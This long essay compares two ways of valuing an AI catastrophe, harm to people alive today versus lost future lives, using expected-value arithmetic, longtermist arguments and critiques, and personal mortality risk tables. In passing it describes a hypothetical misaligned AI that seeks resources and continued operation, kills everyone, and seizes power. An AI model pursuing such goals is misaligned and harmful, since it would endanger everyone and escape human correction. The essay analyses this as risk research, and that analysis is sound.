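# Defining AI catastrophe by harm to people alive today or by lost future value

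## Two ways of counting the loss in an AI catastrophe

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and human extinction is among the gravest of those harms. People who agree that extinction must not happen can still disagree about why it would be so bad. Some think mainly of the deaths of everyone now alive, while others give most weight to the future generations, perhaps spanning millions of years, that would never exist. This disagreement in moral philosophy affects practical questions, such as how much risk a government should let a company take with a new AI system.

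In one scenario, a company trains a very capable AI system that is misaligned, meaning that it learns objectives different from the ones its developers intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that misalignment requires neither consciousness nor hostility, since extra resources or continued operation may simply help a system complete whatever task it has. The system in this scenario pursues them for that reason, every safeguard fails, and everyone on Earth dies. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, because human populations are widely dispersed and even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill them all. Whether or not the scenario could really happen, the two ways of counting differ on what the world would lose if it did.

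Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describe two views of why human extinction would be bad. It could be bad primarily because it harms all the individuals alive at the time, or primarily because it eliminates humanity's whole future. For AI, the present-person case is the argument that a catastrophe matters because of what it would do to people alive now, while the long-future case is the argument that it matters mainly because of the future value it would destroy.

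The two ways of counting are compatible, since someone who counts future lives will normally count present ones too. People disagree about whether lives that never begin add to the loss and, if they do, whether they add so much that present deaths barely affect the total.

### The moral views behind the two answers

According to the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and in this debate "someone" usually means someone already alive. Extinction is an awkward case for this view because the people who would have been born in 2150 will never exist if humanity ends before then, so it is hard to say whom their absence harms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which focuses on the interests of existing people, with an impersonal one, which also counts all the future generations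 whose existence depends on what people do now.

The total view is the best-known impersonal view. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, so one more happy life makes the world better. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) observes that the total view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, while the implications of a person-affecting view are much less clear. She also notes that some philosophers reach a similar verdict on extinction without adding up wellbeing.

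*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes longtermists as holding that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and reports that many of them regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. Strong longtermism holds that this priority usually outweighs everything else. The total view supports longtermism but does not entail it, because a person could accept that future happiness counts in full and still doubt that anyone today can predictably change how much of it there will be.

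An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, whether or not anyone dies. Greaves shows why defining it simply as human extinction is inadequate. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction should count. Some outcomes without extinction also look about as bad. Her examples include a nuclear war after which a small surviving population never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to keep the whole world permanently in misery.

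Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, which excludes the terror and suffering of the event. She adds that when people classify something as an existential catastrophe, they are thinking primarily of its effects across the whole of the future and only secondarily of the harm in the event itself, though that harm is large by normal standards. The term therefore already implies a concern with the long-run future. Someone who cares only about people now alive can dread the same event as much as anyone does, but they dread the harm to those people rather than the loss of future value that makes the event "existential".

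### When, whom, and what kind of loss

Arguments about AI risk often fail to separate the questions of when the danger would arrive, whom it would harm, and whether the harm is death or the loss of a future.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers arguing, roughly, that if the danger is centuries away, present action is unlikely to affect it and later people will be better placed to act. Since there are also severe threats today, they conclude that AI extinction should not dominate current priorities. This argument depends on when the danger would arrive, not on who counts morally. A firm believer in the total view could accept it if she agreed about the date, while someone who cares only about people alive today would reject the premise that the danger is distant if he expected dangerous AI within five years.

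The same confusion occurs when people set "immediate" harms from AI against "distant" ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses those words for a dispute over priorities that also involves poverty, global health and climate change. The words suit a contrast between a biased hiring system this year and a rogue superintelligence next century, but they don't suit the scenario above if it happens in 2030, because it would immediately harm everyone alive and also remove everything that was to come later. A longtermist who expects the danger soon therefore has as much reason to hurry as someone who fears for her own life, even if most of the value at stake lies far in the future.

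The other confusion arises because "existential" resembles "extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists permanent human disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as existential risks, alongside the direct killing of everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to get it back, and note that people could remain materially prosperous throughout. Such a world might have no more deaths than usual.

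The following cases show how far the three questions come apart.

| Case | When | Who loses | What kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone within ten years | Soon | Everyone alive and, if they count, everyone who would have followed | Death and lost potential |
| The same thing happens two centuries from now | Late | Nobody now alive | Death and lost potential |
| A disaster kills 80% of people and the survivors rebuild | Soon | Mostly people now alive | Death, with little lost potential |
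| An AI-backed dictatorship takes permanent control | Soon | Many people now alive and, above all, later generations | Lost potential, perhaps with few deaths |
| Everyone becomes permanently unable to have children | Soon | Would-be parents and, if they count, everyone who would have followed | Lost potential without any killing |

The last case is useful, though it sounds contrived, because it removes the future without killing anyone alive today. Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public about a version of it for that reason.

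### Who counts, and how many of them there are

The present-person and long-future cases are two points on a scale of whose losses a person counts. The scale runs from counting only oneself, through counting everyone alive and then the next few generations as well, to counting all the people who might ever exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces a similar-looking scale devised by Bostrom, but his measures how far the damage reaches. It runs from personal risks through local, global and trans-generational ones to "pan-generational" risks, which affect almost all future generations. Human extinction is pan-generational on Bostrom's scale even for someone who thinks that only the losses of people alive today matter.

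The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. The US Census Bureau projects the same figure for July 2026, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). Bostrom assumes that each person has a round 40 years left, based on subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. This rough estimate is probably low, because people who have reached 30 have survived the dangers of childhood and can expect to live past 73. At 40 years each, about 330 billion years of life would be lost if everyone alive today died.

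The loss has to be measured in years of life as well as deaths, because everyone alive today will die eventually anyway. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million. That is about 170,000 a day, which is also Bostrom's figure for deaths from disease, ageing and other ordinary causes. At the 2025 rate, it would take 130 years for as many people to die as would die at once in the scenario.

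Counting everyone's children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, as well as the people alive today, only roughly doubles the total. Ritchie and Mathieu give 132 million births for 2025, and the UN projections they cite stay near 135 million a year for two decades, then decline slowly. This would mean about 9 to 10 billion births over 75 years, which is enough time for those three generations to be born.

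Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by Bostrom, which he considers conservative, that humanity's potential is "at least 10^16 human lives of normal duration", or ten million billion. The estimate rests on assumptions about how long humanity could last and how many people could live at one time. If it is even roughly right, the 8.2 billion people alive today make up less than a millionth of that total.

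Practical arguments use numbers of this size to calculate expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss among people now living is 1% of 8.2 billion, or 82 million lives. If 10^16 future lives were otherwise certain to follow, the expected loss among them is 100 trillion. If humanity would otherwise have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a future that large, the expected loss is still 100 billion lives, over a thousand times the loss among the living. The exact size of the future therefore matters less than one might think, unless the chance of reaching it is minute. The comparison depends more on the moral premise that a life that never begins counts as a loss. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view rejects that premise,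 and so can accept all these figures and still count only the expected loss of 82 million lives.

### What depends on the choice

Whether we define AI catastrophe by harm to people alive today or by lost future value affects which outcomes rank as worst, how much risk is acceptable, what deserves money and effort first, and how to persuade other people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison that shows how the two ways of counting rank catastrophes differently. In the version that Schubert and colleagues use, the three possible outcomes are no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the 80% catastrophe would kill about 6.6 billion people, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. The first step therefore does most of the harm if we count deaths. But if the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could recover,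 only the second step would end humanity's future, and the long-future argument therefore ranks it as far worse.

Counting only the people alive today can justify taking more risk with AI than counting the long future does. People alive today stand to gain if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, cures disease and ageing, and many of them will die if it comes late. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. A delay takes away comparatively little of the long future's value, and Bostrom cites his own earlier work in which even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they make existential catastrophe less likely.

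Someone who counts only the living has to compare AI safety with medicine and poverty relief by what each does for people alive today, so the probability of catastrophe and the cost of reducing it matter a great deal. If 10^16 future lives also count, a very small reduction in risk can look better than almost any other use of money and effort. The choice may also affect which AI dangers to work on, since a permanent dictatorship that kills few people matters far more when its later victims are counted.

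Which way of counting the loss persuades people is a separate question, because an argument that convinces a philosopher may not convince a voter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title appeals to readers' concern for their own lives and the lives of everyone they know, and it doesn't rely on any view about people who do not yet exist.

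## The argument from the value of the long future

The long-future argument combines moral claims about future people with factual claims about AI and about how long humanity could last. Its premises are as follows.

1. Future people count as much as people alive today.
2. Vastly many of them could live.
3. Their lives would mostly be good, and adding good lives makes the world better.
4. An AI catastrophe could permanently prevent those lives.
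5. People today can make such a catastrophe less likely.
6. So even a small reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe has enormous expected value.

Suppose a safety programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, and 10^16 people would live if humanity survived. The expected gain is 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10^10, or ten billion lives. That is more people than are alive today, even though the programme will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Critics either reject one of the premises or doubt that such a small probability should be multiplied by such a large number of lives.

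### Where the large numbers come from

The figure of 10^16 lives comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It is based on the assumptions that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, which gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. The figure leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10^34 years of life. With computer-based minds it is 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

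In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, could support. He assumed that it has about 10^13 stars and that advanced technology could extract 10^42 computer operations per second from each. If simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If ten billion biological people lived around each star instead, it could hold 10^23 people. Although these figures make each year of delay in settling space look like a huge loss, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because extinction would forfeit all of that future value.

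The argument depends little on the exact figures, as an error in Bostrom's 2013 paper illustrates. Bostrom gives the 10^52 estimate a 1% chance of being correct and considers a risk reduction of 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives, but the paper gives the equivalent of 10^20, and a reader asked for help with the arithmetic in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The printed figure was ten billion times too small, yet it supported Bostrom's point just as well. The argument can therefore withstand very large errors, but this also means that hardly any discovery about the size of the future could count against it.

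### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the large numbers to draw a conclusion about priorities. They argue that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (from about 100 years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. They add that people *ought* to choose such options even if morality isn't only about producing good outcomes, because the stakes are very high and the sacrifices are modest.

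Greaves and MacAskill use the idea of a persistent state to answer the objection that the effects of anything done today will fade long before the far future. A persistent state is a condition that the world tends to remain in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example. A world controlled by a superintelligence could be another, whether the system has seized power for itself or a dictator has given it his own goals to enforce after his death. If the world is about to settle into one of several such states, a small influence on which one it enters could matter for as long as that state lasts.

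They then compare the value of $100 spent in different ways. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of catastrophes. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the expected number of future lives is 10^24, the $1 billion saves 10^19 of them, or a trillion for every $100. The table gives the number of lives saved per $100 under each of their three estimates of the number of future lives. The smallest estimate, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years.

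| Use of the $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only long-term option that beats malaria nets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the claim that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk is their own estimate. They reply that one would have to be unreasonably pessimistic to reverse the result. Under the smallest estimate of the future's size, AI safety would lose to malaria nets if the risk were only 0.001% and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that risk.

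This reply assumes that safety work is more likely to help than to backfire. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to benefit the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, because they could not have foreseen the value of science. Greaves and MacAskill still think it reasonable to act on the best estimates available. That seems right, but it justifies acting under uncertainty and does not make the figure of a trillion lives any more reliable.

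The argument also concerns how to spend the next dollar, not the whole budget. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind.

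### Whether future people count equally

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Even at a rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth only as much as about 100 years counted at full weight. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails at any positive rate, though they report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero.

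In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf argues for a discount rate that rises over time. He observes that people mourn recent tragedies more than the Black Death, and he responds to MacAskill's example of a hiker who leaves broken glass on a trail. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether a child cuts herself on it next week or in a century. Karpf replies that over a century many other people could have picked up the glass, so responsibility gradually passes from the hiker to society.

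The comparison with mourning is weak, because how much people grieve for an event is a poor measure of how bad it was. The point about responsibility is better, and it applies to many long-term problems that later generations will be able to fix, but not to extinction, after which there would be no later generations. Karpf's practical worry is that a preoccupation with existential risk becomes an excuse to neglect poverty, racism and climate change, and one can share that worry without giving future people less weight.

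Someone could also count each future person equally and still refuse to add up the benefits to them. On anti-aggregative views, a tiny benefit to each of an enormous number of people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one person. A donation to AI safety improves any particular future person's prospects very slightly, while a malaria net may save a child's life. Greaves and MacAskill respond that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made a negligible difference to any one other person, yet may have had a duty to fight. They admit in a footnote that the soldier was not passing up a chance to save identified people. According to *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, longtermism conflicts so deeply with these views that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to accommodate them.

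### Whether adding happy lives makes the world better

The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Many people believe that a couple who decide not to have a child have done nothing wrong, even if the child would have been happy. Most of them also think it would be wrong to conceive a child knowing that its life would be unrelieved agony. In *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term*, Thomas considers how to fit the asymmetry into a complete moral theory that also deals sensibly with uncertainty.

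On a strict version of the asymmetry, miserable future lives count against humanity's survival, while happy ones count for nothing. If 10^16 people would live and one in a thousand of them would be miserable, the 10^13 miserable lives would make the far future look like something to prevent. A more moderate version lets happy lives offset miserable ones but gives them no further weight. The far future is then neutral at best, and the reasons to prevent extinction have to concern people who already exist.

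Even on the total view, whether the result is positive or negative depends on how good future lives would be. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that they would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But such a civilisation might not choose to provide them. If the average future life were bad, the ten billion expected lives in the example would count against the safety programme.

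Greaves and MacAskill grant that, on a person-affecting approach, extinction is in itself at worst neutral. They respond with the example of a world controlled by a superintelligence, which might contain a vast population with or without safety work. Safety work could make those lives go better. Southan (2022), in his *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, describes this as a way to argue for strong longtermism without assuming that it is good to add happy lives.

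The problem with this response is that almost any major policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. On the narrowest person-affecting views, one cannot compare a free society with a dictatorship in 2300 if different people live in each. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. Climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to protect future people from climate change.

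This is a strong argument for worrying about permanent dictatorship, but a much weaker one for worrying that AI will kill everyone. If that happened, there would be no later lives to go better or worse, unless the AI system created other conscious beings. Anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can therefore agree that AI safety matters for the long future but deny that extinction is the main reason.

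### How continuing danger shrinks the future

The figure of 10^16 assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) considers what happens if the danger never goes away, without disputing the total view or the use of expected value.

In his simplest model, humanity faces the same probability *r* of extinction in every century. It survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is the sum of this series, (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four if *r* is 20% and 999 if *r* is 0.1%. Preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened this century secures this century and an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* more, for a total of 1/*r*.

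Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a billion people live in each century. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, averting it now adds an average of five centuries, or five billion lives. The one-in-a-million reduction is then worth 5,000 lives instead of ten billion. If Greaves and MacAskill's AI calculation assumes the same continuing risk, with their figure of ten billion lives per century on Earth, $100 saves about 0.05 lives. That is still twice what malaria nets achieve, but far less than a trillion.

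So people who think the danger is great have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In Thorstad's model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk is worth only one century. The value rises if each century is better than the last, but it remains modest when risk is high. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only 4.5 times the present century.

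Avoiding this problem requires believing that humanity is living through a short dangerous period before a long safe one, which Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils. The next table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life at their present value.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
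|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk after that has to be very low. Reaching Bostrom's ten million centuries would require a risk of about one in ten million per century. That is at least ten times lower than the historical rate of mass extinctions, which Greaves and MacAskill put at one every 30 to 100 million years. A technological civilisation might survive some of those, however.

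Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk that much. But he leaves out an important argument, that AI itself might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. People who expect this think superintelligence will lead either to catastrophe or to lasting safety. Thorstad's objection has much less force against their view, but their argument from the value of the long future then depends on a prediction about what a successful superintelligence would do for millions of years.

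The other reply is that nobody should be certain about *r*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a full billion years. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20%, but sees a 1% chance that it will fall to one in ten million after this century. Averaged over both possibilities, the one-in-a-million reduction is worth about 100 million lives, almost all of them from the unlikely one. I doubt many people could honestly put that possibility several orders of magnitude below 1%, but the calculation requires the risk to fall that far.

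Thorstad could accept this arithmetic and still ask why so much should rest on the unlikely branch.

### Whether preventing extinction is uniquely valuable

Alexandrie and Eden raise a different problem in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They accept that future lives count fully and that there could be astronomically many. But they question the assumption that after any catastrophe short of extinction, humanity would recover and eventually reach the same population as it would have without the catastrophe.

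Whether a population would recover from a catastrophe depends on why people have children. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land and food each, so they raise more children and the population eventually recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, a population that loses half its members stays half as large as it would have been. In a third model, which economists use for modern societies, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents then lose more earnings by spending time on children, which can keep the population down or shrink it further.

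Alexandrie and Eden's most general result concerns a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before, earns the same wage and has the same number of children. The population therefore stays at half of what it would have been, and half of all future lives are lost. Per person killed, such a war does as much long-run damage as extinction.

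The same reasoning applies to saving lives by ordinary means. Alexandrie and Eden consider a package that combines malaria nets, at about $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of capital for each survivor to keep capital per person constant. On their assumptions, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives to a future of 10^24. This is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness, but Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety is nearly four times higher. Alexandrie and Eden use the package to show that preventing extinction need not be the best way to increase the number of future lives. They don't recommend the package itself.

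The weak point is the assumption that a difference in population would last for millions of years. The largest estimates of the future involve space settlement, where energy and room to live would probably limit the population eventually. Under these Malthusian conditions, humanity would recover from smaller disasters. But permanently increasing the available resources would then also increase the number of future lives, so doing that would still compete with preventing extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that many interventions can compete with existential risk reduction even if strong longtermism is true.

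### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Greaves and MacAskill think the use of very small probabilities is one of the most plausible places for their argument to fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option. Yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles once the prize is large enough.

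Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that starts with a guaranteed benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success and a much larger prize than the one before. Every step looks like an improvement, but the last gamble offers almost no chance of winning anything. A person who rejects the last gamble must refuse some step along the way, and at that step no increase in the prize would make up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning.

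In the case of AI, the probabilities are much smaller for an individual than for a society. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. People routinely guard against smaller risks, for example by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, so it would not be strange for a society to spend the $1 billion. A donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals.

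The calculation depends on a second unlikely outcome, a very large future. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, far more than any smaller scenario. Someone who distrusts such reasoning can use their Earth-only estimate of 10^14 lives, on which $100 of AI safety spending still saves 100 lives, or 4,000 times as many as the same amount spent on malaria nets. That result assumes that humanity lasts for about a million years and that $1 billion of this spending achieves as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

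## The argument from the deaths of people now living

The present-person case makes no claim about how many people could live in the future, or about whether their lives would make the world better. It runs like this:

1. Killing everyone now alive would be among the worst things that could happen.
2. There is a real chance that AI will do so within the lifetimes of people now alive.
3. People can lower that chance.
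4. So lowering it should be among the world's most urgent tasks, whatever anyone thinks about distant generations.

Few people dispute the first premise, so most of the disagreement is about technology and politics. But for this argument to work, the probability of extinction has to be much higher than in the long-future argument. If only the living count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths, and many other problems deserve more concern.

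Scott Alexander made this argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) to effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He wrote that misaligned AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone that reader knows. He relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. Someone can share his alarm without agreeing that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as she does. MacAskill replied in a comment that people who join for this reason might drift away if AI progress slowed and the near-term danger came to look small. His logic is right, since someone who counts only the living has no reason to act on a distant danger.

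### Yudkowsky and Soares's claim

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They add that they are not exaggerating.

They first have to show that superintelligence is possible. According to a review in Lawfare, they point out that companies could use AI to automate AI research, and that no law of physics limits machine intelligence to the human level. They then argue that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop goals of its own, that these goals will bring it into conflict with people, and that people would lose. They think governments can still prevent this because nobody has built such a system yet.

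Much of the criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns its certainty. *Book Review*, a sympathetic piece on the forum LessWrong, accepts the thesis but inserts "probably" before "dies". *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a hostile piece, estimates only a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, plus perhaps 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. Even a 2.6% chance of everyone being killed or disempowered would still be alarming.

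Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. On the book's website, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they observe that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. They also note that the forecast date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years. They conclude that governments must act without knowing the date. That is reasonable advice for governments, but people who want to estimate their own risk need at least a rough date, because they have to multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives in their lifetime by the chance that it then kills them.

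### The risk to one person

The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, and in *Full speed ahead!* he writes of his prospects of reaching 65 rather than dying first in an AI apocalypse. Actuaries have a standard way to put numbers on such a worry. Let *h*₁ be the probability of dying in the first year, *h*₂ the probability of dying in the second year for someone who survives the first, and so on. The probability of dying within *n* years is then

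P = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

If the yearly risk *h* stays the same, this becomes 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A 30-year-old's chance of dying before 50 is about 4%, somewhat lower in British life tables and somewhat higher in American ones. This corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.2%. If there is also a probability *p* that AI kills everyone during those 20 years, the total risk of dying before 50 is 1 − 0.96 × (1 − *p*), because reaching 50 requires surviving both dangers. The last column of the table gives AI's share of that total, assuming both yearly risks stay constant.

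| Chance that AI kills everyone within 20 years | Her total risk of dying before 50 | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 4% | 7.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 72% |
| 25% | 28.0% | 88% |

At 4%, AI is as likely to kill her as everything else combined. If no other cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, AI becomes the most likely single cause at about 1% over the 20 years, or one in 2,000 a year. The exact threshold depends on how one groups the causes, since "cancer" accounts for many more deaths than "lung cancer". Age matters more, because a 75-year-old already has a high chance of dying within 20 years, and an extra 1% hardly changes it.

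If a 30-year-old agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, even a 1% chance that someone builds it in the next 20 years would make AI her most likely cause of early death.

### "My most likely reason to die young"

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) made this kind of calculation well known among people who worry about AI. The pseudonymous writer, a 23-year-old man in Britain, was tired of hearing AI safety called a longtermist cause. He used Cotra's forecast, which gave a little under an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would arrive by 2052. He multiplied this by a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, taken from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and got a 3.7% risk of death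 from AI over 30 years. British actuarial tables gave him a 5.3% risk from everything else. If he did die within 30 years, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

The blogger nostalgebraist found that the spreadsheet discounted ordinary deaths for the chance that the writer had already died, but did not do the same for deaths from AI. Correcting this mistake lowers the 41% only slightly.

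His other criticism was that the 41% shouldn't motivate anyone. He argued that buses will always look worse than Alzheimer's disease if one counts only early deaths, because Alzheimer's rarely kills young people, yet nobody concludes that buses matter more. The statistic would suit someone who placed no value on his life after 2052. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that a person does lose more by dying early, since someone who avoids a bus at 23 may have 60 years left, while someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else.

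Both points are sound, and counting years of life takes them into account. Suppose the 30-year-old would otherwise expect to live another 50 years, and has a 4% risk of dying from AI, spread over the next 20 years. If AI killed her, she would on average die at about 40 and lose 40 years of life. Her expected loss is therefore 0.04 × 40, or 1.6 years. That is a serious loss, though it sounds much less dramatic than "my most likely reason to die young". The estimate also leaves out the years that successful AI might add to her life.

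### The sum with newer estimates

The forecasts behind the post are now more than four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is especially useful for updating the post because it concerns deaths. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

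Grace and colleagues (2024) report an older and much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was answered by 1,321 of them, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds a list of well-known individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

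Turning these figures into one person's risk requires assumptions. For the institute's panel, the low end of each range below assumes that the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, and the high end assumes that it kills everyone. The other estimates have no date, so their low end assumes the risk is spread evenly over a century, and their high end assumes it all falls in the next 20 years. Both ends assume that the catastrophe kills everyone.

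| Estimate | As published | Risk to a 30-year-old before age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | 1% by 2050 | 0.08% to 0.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 5% by 2050 | 0.4% to 4% |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 1% to 5% |
| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* | 2.6% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| LeCun | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | 2% to 20% |
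| Yudkowsky | above 95% | above 45% |

Anyone who accepts Hinton's figure should regard AI as the most likely cause of a 30-year-old's early death, even using the conversion that gives the lowest risk of death. In the panel's slow scenario, the risk stays below the 1% threshold. In its rapid scenario, the risk reaches the threshold if the catastrophe kills about a quarter of humanity on average. The title of the 2022 post is therefore defensible on many informed estimates, but it requires assuming either fast progress or a fairly pessimistic view of what follows.

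### What the estimates mix together

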